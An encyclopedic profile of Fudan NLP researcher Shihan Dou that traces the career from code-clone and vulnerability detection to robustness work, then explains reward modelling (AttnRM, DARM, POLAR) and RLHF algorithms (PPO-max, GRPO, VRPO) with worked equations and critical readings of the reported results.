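# Shihan Dou: Career and Research on Training Language Models at Fudan University

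## Career, collaborators and present role

Shihan Dou is a computer scientist who studies how to train and test large language models. Most of Dou's papers come from the Natural Language Processing (NLP) Group at Fudan University in Shanghai, and they usually have many authors. Dou is first author of *LoRAMoE* (2024), on fine-tuning a model without damaging what it already knows; *StepCoder* (2024), on training models to write programs; and the paper that introduced AttnRM (2025), a way to make reward models take more account of the question. CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can learn something new from the text it is given. The *Shihan Dou* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Dou as second of 27 authors on the first part of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (July 2023) and fifth on the second part (January 2024).

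Apart from CL-bench, these papers deal with what developers do to a language model after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example instructions and answers. They then collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one, and use them to train a separate reward model that scores new answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next piece of text.

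### Beginnings in software security

Dou came to language models from computer security. Dou's bio on the *shihan dou* page of Underline, a site for conference recordings, lists a bachelor's degree in information security from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in 2021. Dou's first publication, as third of eight authors, came a year earlier. *SCDetector* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2020) described a system that detects code clones, which are pieces of code that do the same job even if they are written differently. Finding clones helps with maintenance, since a bug in one copy is often in the others.

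SCDetector turns each piece of code into a set of tokens that carry some information about the program's structure. It then feeds two such sets to a Siamese network, a pair of identical neural networks whose outputs show how similar the inputs are. In tests by Yueming Wu and colleagues on two large datasets, SCDetector did better than four earlier detectors and took about a fourteenth of the time of CCSharp, an older method based on program graphs. The entry for *SCDetector* in the programme of the 2020 conference on automated software engineering (ASE) lists Huazhong as the affiliation of Dou, Wu and Deqing Zou.

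Wu, Zou and Hai Jin, the last author of SCDetector, also worked with Dou on VulCNN, which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2022. VulCNN detects security vulnerabilities by converting source code into an image and classifying it with an image-recognition network. Dou was again third author. dblp also lists two 2021 papers on Android malware co-authored by Wu and Dou, and a December 2021 preprint on training vulnerability detectors, its earliest listing with Dou as first author.

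Dou continued this work with Wu after moving to Fudan. Their 2024 paper with colleagues, *CC2Vec*, returned to code clones, by which time Wu was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. A 2023 survey with Dou as first author examined how well large language models find code clones. Its co-authors include Wu and two senior members of the Fudan group, Tao Gui and Xuanjing Huang. Dou is also first author, and Wu a co-author, of *MPLSandbox* (2025), a tool that compiles and runs model-written code in isolation and returns what compilers and analysis programs find. Like StepCoder, it uses compiler feedback.

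Bibliographic records suggest that one person wrote all these papers, rather than several researchers who share a name. The conference site Researchr lists SCDetector, VulCNN and CC2Vec on a single profile for Shihan Dou, with Fudan University as the affiliation. The author identifier on CC2Vec also matches the one on Shihan Dou's CSAuthors page, which lists papers on speech reward models and on language-model evaluation.

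### Robustness research at Fudan

Dou's first Fudan papers, from 2022, are about robustness, meaning whether a model that does well on data like its training data still does well on other inputs. One of them, *MINER*, has Xiao Wang as first author and Dou as second. It deals with programs that pick out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Such programs can rely too heavily on names they have memorised and so miss names that are new to them.

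The first-author paper of that year treats the same weakness more generally. For example, a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another can score well by counting shared words if the sentences in most of the "yes" examples share many words. It will then fail on pairs that share words but in which neither sentence follows from the other. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation. A common remedy was to identify the training examples that contain the cue and give them less weight.

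Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022) argued in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* that this remedy wastes data, because a model that gives little weight to an example with a misleading cue also learns little from the example's useful parts. Their two-step method works on features, the numbers the network uses to represent a sentence internally.

The first step is to decorrelate the features. If the feature that tracks shared words rises and falls with the one that tracks meaning, training cannot separate them. The method therefore re-samples the training examples with weights that make the features vary independently. Ordinary correlation is too weak a test of independence because it only detects straight-line relations. For instance, if x is spread symmetrically around zero, x and x² have zero correlation even though x determines x². Dou, Zheng and colleagues used Random Fourier Features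 to detect such relations. In their standard form, these are functions √2·cos(ωx + φ), with the frequency ω and the shift φ drawn at random. If two features stay uncorrelated after passing through many such functions, they are close to statistically independent.

Making features independent does not identify the useful ones, so the second step purifies them. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. A training objective of this type pushes the network towards features relevant to the task. The order of the steps presumably matters, because a cue that still varies with the right answer would also look relevant.

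The team reported better results than competing methods on two well-studied language-understanding tasks. This is fairly limited evidence for a general claim about spurious correlations, and the classifiers of the time were far smaller than today's language models. In *Kernel-Whitening* (2022), Songyang Gao, Dou and two senior colleagues instead transformed the sentence representations to remove the correlations, using about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

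Dou was second author on three 2023 papers about adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, found that these inputs tend to sit in steep, narrow dips of the loss, a measure of the model's error, while normal inputs sit in flatter regions. Their detector changes each input slightly and measures how far the loss can rise. Across three text-classification tasks and four kinds of attack, it beat earlier detectors by an average of 6.6 points of F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The other two papers, both with Gao as first author, introduced a detector that works without the original training data and a training method that needs no adversarial examples and took up to 70% less time than the best existing ones.

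Dou's research subject then changed quickly. The first *Secrets of RLHF* paper appeared in July 2023, the LoRAMoE preprint in December and the StepCoder preprint in February 2024. The earlier concern with shortcuts partly carried over, since a reward model can also rely on them, for example by judging an answer with little regard to the question.

### The Fudan NLP Group

According to the Fudan NLP Lab's introduction, Wu Lide founded the lab more than 40 years ago, and it was among the first in China to work on natural language processing and information retrieval. Its earlier work included question answering and social media analysis, and it released FudanNLP, an open-source system for processing Chinese.

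Xuanjing Huang, a professor at Fudan's School of Computer Science, heads the lab. Huang received a doctorate there in 1998, and Dou's bio on Underline lists Huang as Dou's adviser. The Fudan NLP Lab's staff page lists Qi Zhang as a professor and Tao Gui as a pre-tenured associate professor. Their names usually come at or near the end of the author list, where this field tends to put senior researchers. Author order roughly indicates who did most of the work on a paper, but not who had which idea.

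On 30 November 2026, the *Shihan Dou* page in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, listed 37 papers. Huang co-authored 31 of them and Gui 27. The page lists Qi Zhang twice as a co-author, once with 25 papers and once with 6. If both entries are for the Fudan professor, the total is 31, the same as Huang's. Among the less senior researchers, Zhiheng Xi co-authored 14 papers with Dou, Ming Zhang 12 and Junjie Ye 10.

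Dou is first author of five of the 37 papers, second author of six, and a middle author on nearly all the others, so the list as a whole does not represent Dou's own research programme. JanusMM, a 2026 benchmark on self-deprecating memes, may be by a different Shihan Dou, since it has none of the usual Fudan co-authors. The Anthology leaves out most of the software papers and many preprints. CSAuthors, which covers computer science more widely, lists at least 70 papers between 2020 and 2025.

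### Present role

In 2026 Dou had ties to both Fudan and Tencent, the Chinese internet company. The clearest evidence is a preprint of 10 April 2026 that lists affiliations separately for each of its eleven authors. *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists Dou, the fourth author, under both Tencent's Large Language Model Department and Fudan University.

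*CL-bench* and *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up built on material from everyday life, are less specific about affiliations. Both put "Hunyuan Team, Tencent" and "Fudan University" under the author list as a whole, without assigning anyone to either. Hunyuan is Tencent's family of AI models. Dou is listed first on both papers, with two others credited as equal contributors on CL-bench and three on the follow-up. Dou is also a corresponding author of CL-bench, with Gui and Pluto Zhou.

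Two further details are consistent with the Tencent affiliation. The *Shihan Dou* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lists Dou as a member of the Tencent organisation, and Dou published the CL-bench Life dataset under that organisation's name. KrASIA reported in *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* (2026) that Yao Shunyu, the last-named author of both CL-bench papers, heads Tencent's language-model department.

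Dou's type of position at Tencent is not public. The double affiliation could reflect a job, an internship or a joint research project. Dou's current status at Fudan is also unclear. On a GitHub profile, Dou writes "I am a student at Fudan NLP Group", but this undated text was already online in 2025, before the Tencent affiliation appeared. An undated bio on Underline describes Dou as a "post-graduate student", which could mean a master's or a doctoral student. Dou may have since finished a degree.

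### Public statements on AI safety

Dou has no known interviews, policy talks or signed statements on AI safety or governance. This is weak evidence that none exist, since a remark in a Chinese-language talk or on social media would be easy to miss. The two presentations on Underline cover technical papers, one on spurious correlations and the other on detecting adversarial examples.

Dou has, however, co-authored technical work that bears on safety, including studies of language models' vulnerabilities. Dou was eighth of 13 authors on a 2025 paper by Chenhao Huang and colleagues about a training framework called COCOA. The framework repeatedly revises a written set of principles in response to a model's observed behaviour and trains the model to follow the revised version. Without any human labelling, it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful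 requests, from 0.741 to 0.935. Dou is also fifth of 12 authors on *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, whose first author is Enyu Zhou. The paper describes a system for people who have only a vague idea of what they want from an AI agent. Before the agent starts work, the system breaks the request into small decisions that the user can make with little effort.

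## How reward models learn preferences and what they miss

A reward model turns people's choices between answers into a score that reinforcement learning can use. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

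−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation. The answer the labeller preferred is y_w (w for "winner"), the other answer is y_l (l for "loser"), and r(x, y) is the score the model gives to answer y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

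The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 3 on another. The gradient that pushes two scores apart also shrinks as the difference grows, because it is proportional to 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.27 at a difference of 1 and 0.02 at a difference of 4. Once the model has separated most pairs using one cue, further training does little to make it learn a better one.

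### Scoring well without the prompt

A reward model may rely on a cue that has nothing to do with the prompt. In an example from *RRM* (2024), 80% of the winning answers are longer than the losing ones, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

Other cues can further raise the accuracy of a reward model that ignores the question. Suppose that in eight of ten pairs the worse answer is rude or garbled, so anyone could reject it without seeing the question. In the other two pairs, both answers are well written and only the question determines which is better. A model that ignores the question gets the eight easy pairs right and, on average, guesses one of the other two correctly, for an accuracy of 90%.

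Pairing the same answers with a different question can show that a reward model ignores the question. "Paris" is a better answer than "Rome" if the question is about the capital of France, but a worse one if it is about the capital of Italy. A model that ignores the question gives each answer the same score both times, so it ranks exactly one of the two pairs correctly.

Researchers outside the Fudan group have described the same weakness. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argued that standard training widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers while overlooking the prompt. They split the reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) treats surface cues as a problem in the data as well as the model, because the cues often predict which answer people chose.

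### Finding doubtful labels by vote

The labels are also unreliable. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled its data only about 63% of the time, according to a figure cited in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The team, with Dou as fifth author, looked for bad labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

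They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result over the ten models to get what they called the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models tended to score the rejected answer higher even after training on the opposite label. One pair, in which the labeller chose a refusal over an answer that gave a singer's home address, had a strength of 9.16.

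To check the vote, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a held-out set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. This is good evidence that the vote finds questionable labels, but weaker evidence that the majority is right, since ten models trained on the same data will share many biases. A label that reflects an unusual but sincere preference could also look like a mistake.

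The team then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other tenths were useful, but the strongest tenth was not the best on its own, perhaps because its pairs contain simple patterns that a model can learn without learning much else.

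The paper's main remedies change the labels or the loss:

- **Flipping** swaps the winner and the loser in pairs that the vote marks as wrong.
- **Label smoothing** treats a label as probably right. If p is the probability the model gives to the labelled winner, the loss becomes −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p). With α = 0.1 this is lowest at p = 0.9, a score difference of about 2.2, so training stops pulling the scores apart beyond that point.
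- **An adaptive margin** demands a larger gap where the preference is strong. In its usual form the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m), where m is the margin. With scores of 2 and 1 and a margin of 0.5, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.47. The paper prints the margin outside σ, where it would have no effect on training, but this is presumably a misprint.

The team used the resulting reward models to train policies and had GPT-4-turbo compare the answers. The policies improved clearly on harmful prompts but less on ordinary requests for help.

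As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers become less like those in the preference pairs, and Wang and colleagues found that the reward model then has trouble telling them apart. Their method, MetaRM, first moves the reward model's weights a small step in the direction that spreads out the scores of the policy's new answers. It then uses those shifted weights to compute the usual loss on the old preference pairs, and uses the result to update the original weights. In effect, the reward model learns most from the old pairs that also help it tell the new answers apart. With this method, the team could repeat RLHF for three or four rounds and still see improvement.

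### AttnRM and attention to the prompt

In *Lost in the Context* (2025), Dou, Chen and colleagues examined how much reward models use the prompt, which the paper calls the context. Dou shares first authorship with Jiayi Chen and Chenhao Huang, and the paper lists Dou under both Fudan and ByteDance's Seed team. Its concern is similar to that of Dou's 2022 paper on spurious correlations, namely that a cue that works on the training data may fail elsewhere.

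The team first examined attention weights, which set how much information each token draws from each earlier token in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, starting from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and measured the last token's attention weights because the model computes its score from that token.

Between 60% and 89% of the last token's attention, depending on the layer, went to special tokens that mark the start of the text and the end of the context. The context received between 5% and 22%. This small share is only limited evidence that the model makes little use of the prompt, because the answer received just 6% to 20%, and in nearly every group of layers no more than the context did. The marker at the end of the context can also attend to the whole context, so the last token may get information about the prompt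 through it.

Next, the team deleted the context step by step from the beginning. Accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.5% after they removed 90% of it, and to 61.8% after they removed 97%. They concluded that the model relies mostly on the answer. But the last tenth of a conversation usually contains the latest question, and the team's analysis found that the relevant parts tend to be near the end. The drop between 90% and 97% shows that this last stretch mattered quite a lot to the model, so the test mainly shows that the model made little use of the earlier conversation.

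In another test, they edited a conversation so that a good answer no longer fitted. The user originally asked for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, but in the edited version asked how to reduce their environmental impact. The answer, which was about meal preparation, scored 3.06 before the edit and 2.91 after. Such cases are hard to interpret because the pairwise loss does not make scores comparable between prompts.

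The most convincing test compares answers under the same prompt, using RPR, a dataset in which changing the scenario reverses which of two answers is better. The reward model failed to switch its preference in 81% of cases. This is close to the result expected from a model that ignores the scenario, though the HH-RLHF training data may contain few scenarios of this kind.

AttnRM adds two terms to the usual loss:

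−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − βZ + γJ

Z is the strength of the last token's attention to the context, averaged over tokens and layers, and J measures how unevenly that attention falls on the tokens. Both are averages over the two answers. Training lowers the loss by raising Z and reducing J. Without J, the model could raise Z by attending strongly to a few tokens that happen to be useful in the training set. The coefficients β and γ, which the team set to 0.5 and 0.2, weight the terms.

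Before training, the team split each context of more than 300 tokens into ten equal segments and had another language model, such as GPT-4o, decide whether each segment mattered for judging the answers. The attention terms apply only to the relevant segments, because more attention to every part of a long conversation would not necessarily help.

On four tests unlike the training data, average accuracy rose from 58.80% to 60.74%. The gain is small, and on one of the tests, SHP, even AttnRM reached only 53.97%, where guessing would give 50%. The differences between the trained policies were larger. GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts per task from a policy trained with AttnRM and from one trained with a standard reward model:

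| Task | AttnRM better | Tie | Standard better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36 | 44 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 38 | 40 | 22 |
| Summarisation | 62 | 9 | 29 |

The summarisation result is clear and fits the explanation, because nobody can judge a summary without the original text. The first two results are based on only 56 and 60 decided comparisons, and are barely larger than chance would readily produce.

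Ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, suggest that each part helped. Excluding ties, the full method with GPT-4o won 63.8% of comparisons on familiar types of prompt and 65.1% on unfamiliar ones. These figures fell to 54.7% and 54.1% without the attention-strength term, and to 57.5% and 62.8% without the selection of relevant segments. GPT-4o contributed to the best version's training and also judged its answers, which could favour that version somewhat.

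### Is attention good evidence of what a model uses?

Attention shows where information could have come from, but not how much that information changed the score. A token can receive a high weight and contribute little, and information can reach the last token indirectly. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) introduces a reward model that scores attention directly. Citing experiments in which researchers intervened on particular parts of a network, the paper treats attention patterns as "partial observations" of the computation behind a model's behaviour.

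Dou and colleagues also compared the reward model's attention when it judged correctly and incorrectly, and concluded that it attends more to the context when it is right. Their published maps do not quite show this, because the values in each row add up to about one. The maps therefore show how attention is distributed within the context, but not how much the context receives in total.

In *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, a related paper with Dou as third author, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) blame the one-way design of these networks, in which a token can attend only to what comes before it. Another version of the paper, *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025), reports that attention rises fairly steadily along the text in correct judgements and jumps near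 the end in wrong ones. This is again a correlation, and it comes from the same group.

The AttnRM ablations are better evidence because the team changed the attention and then measured the result. Even so, extra terms in a loss can help for other reasons, such as by making it harder for a model to fit noise. Changing the prompt and checking whether the ranking changes is a more direct test. For the RPR experiment, the team reports the standard model's 81% failure rate but not the rate for AttnRM.

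### DARM and dependence on the prompt

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, with Dou as third of 12 authors, act on the score itself and not on attention. They trace the neglect of context to training pairs in which the quality of an answer hardly depends on the prompt, like the eight easy pairs in the example above. Their remedy adds a term for conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prompt reveals about the score once the answer is known. With X for the prompt, R for the score and Y for the answer, its standard definition is:

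I(X; R | Y) = H(R | Y) − H(R | X, Y)

H stands for uncertainty, as in the 2022 work on spurious correlations. Suppose the answer is "Paris" and the question is equally likely to be about France or Italy. If the model gives "Paris" the same score for both questions, the answer alone determines the score, and the term is zero. If it gives a high score for France and a low one for Italy, the answer leaves two equally likely scores and the question determines which one applies, so the term is one bit. Training raises this term while reducing the ordinary loss.

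The ordinary loss is still essential because the added term rewards any dependence on the prompt, sensible or not. A model that scored "Paris" high for Italy and low for France would also get one bit. Mutual information is also hard to compute. *InfoPO* (2025), on a related way of training language models from preferences, uses InfoNCE, which is easier to estimate and never larger than the true mutual information.

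Liu and colleagues report that DARM scored answers more accurately and consistently than strong competing methods, both on data like the training set and on other data, and that it produced better policies. They also report that ablations showed each component was necessary. Their abstract gives no numbers, so it does not show whether DARM improves on AttnRM's rather small accuracy gain.

### Rewards from reference answers and written principles

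Dou is also the first-listed of 22 authors of *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, POLAR, changes what a reward model learns by training it to recognise whether two answers come from the same language model. The paper lists four people as equal contributors and states that Dou did the work during an internship at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

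The idea comes from a known result about RLHF. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the reward and the best possible policy π* are related by:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_init(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Here π_init is the starting policy, and each π gives the probability of writing answer y to prompt x. If β is 1 and the best policy writes an answer twice as often as the starting policy, that answer gets a reward about 0.69 higher than one that both write equally often. A reward therefore measures the difference between two policies, and a model could learn to measure such differences before anyone specifies which policy is desirable.

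In pre-training, the team takes two answers to a prompt, A1 and A2, from one language model and a third, B1, from another. The loss, omitting the prompt for brevity, is −log σ(r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1)), so the reward model learns to score the pair from the same model higher than the mixed pair. This stage needs no human labels. In a second stage, people rank three answers, and the reward model learns to score the pair of best and second-best answers higher than the pair of best and worst. During reinforcement learning, it scores each new answer by comparing it with a reference answer for the same prompt.

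The seven-billion-parameter version of POLAR raised preference accuracy over leading earlier reward models from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and technical tasks, and from 57.9% to 85.5% on creative writing. On average it beat WorldPM, a model about ten times its size, by 5.8 points. These gains are much larger than AttnRM's, but part of the advantage may come from the reference answer, which a traditional reward model does not receive. POLAR also needs a good reference for every training prompt.

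COCOA, the 2025 framework by Chenhao Huang and colleagues, replaces human labels with written principles. It keeps revising them because a model's behaviour can drift during training, and a fixed set may miss problems that appear later. In a second stage, the resulting principles guide reinforcement learning. Besides scoring higher on StrongReject, the model improved its accuracy on Safe-RLHF, another safety test, from 77.76% to 90.64%. Neither result shows whether the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

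### Do better preference scores yield better policies?

A reward model's high accuracy on a preference test does not guarantee a good policy. In the test, the model ranks answers that already exist, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever answers score highest. A reward model could rank 95% of test pairs correctly and still give too much credit to long answers, and a policy trained with it could then learn to write very long ones.

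AttnRM's results suggest that accuracy is still informative, since the larger difference in accuracy went with the larger difference between policies. Its average accuracy was 1.9 points above the standard reward model's, and about 0.7 and 1.0 points above those of WARM and LSAM, two stronger methods. On the two dialogue tasks, the policy trained with AttnRM won 16 more comparisons per 100 than it lost against the standard model's policy, but only 5 to 12 more against the policies trained with the other two. POLAR's results suggest the same, since training with it raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33%. But this compares the trained policy with its starting point, and another reward model might also have produced some of the gain. The teams that developed the methods ran all these tests.

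Wang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on a validation set could be misleading. The ordinary reward model and the one with only an adaptive margin scored highest on the original validation set. But when the team used them to train policies without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, both policies began to change rapidly and erratically late in training. The reward models trained with flipped or smoothed labels scored lower on that validation set but made training steadier. The validation set contained the same kinds of labelling errors as the training data, so a model could score well by learning those errors.

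## Reinforcement learning for dialogue and code

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the main algorithm for updating the policy's weights from reward scores in early large-scale RLHF, and it remains an important baseline, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Dou first applied PPO to dialogue and later to programming, where running the code can replace the reward model.

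### One PPO update

An update starts with a batch of the policy's answers and their scores from the reward model. The reward used in training also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, here the SFT model. For each token y_t in an answer to prompt x, the penalised reward is:

R_t = r_t − η log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_SFT(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here r_t is the reward model's score at the last token and zero at all others, y_<t is the tokens already written, and η scales the penalty. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the SFT model gives it 0.2, the logarithm is 0.69, so with η = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.035. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

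A score of 2 is good if the policy usually gets 1 on that prompt and bad if it usually gets 3. PPO therefore trains a value model as well, which predicts the reward still to come at each point in the answer. The change in its prediction shows whether a token helped:

δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the prediction before the token, V(s_{t+1}) is the prediction after it, and γ discounts later rewards. If the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the token itself earns no reward, δ_t is 0.3 without discounting. The token's advantage, A_t, is the sum of δ_t and the δ values of later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. With a small λ, the advantage depends mostly on the value model's predictions, which may be wrong, while with a λ near 1 it depends on the reward actually earned, which varies a lot from answer to answer.

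PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of this clipped objective:

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

The ratio ρ_t is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. If ε is 0.2 and A_t is 1, raising the token's probability from 0.20 to 0.24 increases the objective from 1 to 1.2. Raising it further to 0.30 adds nothing, so the token stops contributing to the policy's weight update. The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model. Each batch also trains the value model to better predict the rewards that the answers received.

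### PPO-max and the signs of collapse

In 2023, training language models with PPO often failed, and few teams had published working code. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Rui Zheng, Dou, Songyang Gao and colleagues tested many variants of PPO on a seven-billion-parameter model, mostly with Chinese data, and released their code. Zheng, Dou and Gao contributed equally.

With plain PPO, the reward kept rising and the training losses settled, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the answers correspondingly better. The policy had drifted into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated. Longer answers, a growing KL divergence from the SFT model, and falling perplexity did reveal the problem. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token, so it drops when the policy keeps writing the same kind of text. These signals need no human labels,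 but they are most useful late in a run, because early on length and perplexity changed in much the same way under every setting the team tried.

The KL penalty made the largest difference. Anthropic had earlier used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for long runs. Clipping rewards or advantages to a narrow range steadied training for a while, but the warning signs kept growing. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation did not help. A bonus for varied output could work, but only with careful settings. A policy that skipped SFT lost much of its ability to write coherent language. The value model's starting weights made little difference in the end, although training it before the first policy update made the early steps smoother.

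PPO-max is the team's combination of the choices that worked:

- It normalises and clips rewards using their past mean and variance, and applies the KL penalty to every token.
- It starts the value model from the reward model and trains it before the policy begins to change.
- It limits the size of gradients and of changes in the value model's predictions, and learns only from fairly recent answers.
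- It mixes in some ordinary pre-training text to protect the model's general abilities.

The team ran PPO-max for 10,000 steps without a collapse. Annotators preferred the PPO-max model's answers on 62% of English prompts about harmful topics and the SFT model's on 5%. The result was closer on requests for help, at 44% to 30%. Reinforcement learning also cut the models' loss rate against ChatGPT on harmful prompts, as judged by GPT-4, from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. The paper's introduction describes the models' alignment as comparable to ChatGPT's, which is generous, since they still lag behind ChatGPT according to its discussion section.

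The trained model also did worse on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and adding pre-training text reduced the decline. The experiments show fairly clearly how to keep a run of this size stable, but the team mainly aimed for stability and did not test larger models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites *Part I* for PPO-max and for the view that constraints on the policy explain why PPO works.

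### GRPO and the case against a value model

PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the frozen SFT model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model because that model is usually about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory and computing power. The value model is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

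GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a useless paragraph, training makes that paragraph more likely too.

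DeepSeek later used GRPO for its large general model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which presents a training method for mathematics and other reasoning, attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and DeepSeek-R1's success.

### VRPO and noisy rewards

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the value model and improving it, because rewards can be unreliable. An error in the reward passes directly into the advantages, but a value model that has learned from many answers could partly average out such errors, and it gives a signal at every token. Dou is second of 19 authors and one of three equal contributors, and the paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2026.

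VRPO changes the value model in two ways. The first is an information bottleneck, which forces the model to predict the reward from a compressed, slightly random summary of the text. With X for the text, Z for the summary and Y for the reward to come, training aims for a high value of:

I(Z; Y) − βI(X; Z)

I is mutual information, as in the work on spurious correlations and in DARM. The first term favours a summary that predicts the reward, and the second discourages keeping anything else about the text. This should make it harder to memorise a detail that happened to accompany a few wrong rewards.

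The second change adds a frozen output layer from a language model, which turns the value model's internal features into next-token predictions. Two auxiliary losses penalise uncertainty in these predictions and low probabilities for the tokens that came next. The losses apply only to the less predictable tokens, about 80% of the total in the main experiments. This change is meant to keep the value model's features tied to the meaning of the text when the rewards are misleading.

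The dialogue test used customer-service conversations from the device maker Honor and a reward model trained on 36,000 labelled examples. GPT-4o scored the results for task completion, attention to detail and quality of conversation. The table gives the average of the three scores, in per cent:

| Training step | GRPO | PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 83.63 | 88.17 | 88.13 |
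| 100 | 48.10 | 81.40 | 88.07 |
| End | 36.17 | 40.13 | 83.80 |

VRPO avoided the collapse, but it finished about two points below the starting model. Its best score was no higher than PPO's score at step 50, so stopping PPO early would have worked as well. In practice, VRPO gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training, which matters if they cannot test the policy often. Answers grew much longer under PPO and GRPO, the same warning sign the 2023 study had found, but stayed nearly constant in length under VRPO.

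For mathematics and science, the team created noisy labels by having a model answer each question five times and counting the most common answer as correct if enough of the five agreed. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 22.37% to 25.08% under VRPO, but fell to 20.60% under PPO and 14.41% under GRPO. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 34.64% to 38.14% under VRPO, compared with 34.55% for PPO and 35.19% for GRPO.

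VRPO's lead over newer methods is less secure. With Qwen2.5-7B, Dr. GRPO, a revised version of GRPO, reached 23.65%, and its whole gap to VRPO comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem benchmark on which VRPO solved three more problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, every method made the model worse at mathematics, although the decline was smallest with VRPO.

Ablations on four mathematics tests suggest that the two changes work best together. Accuracy was about 37.4% before training, 38.5% with only the bottleneck, 39.3% with only the auxiliary losses and 42.4% with both. In these runs the team trained on the test questions, using voted answers as labels, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

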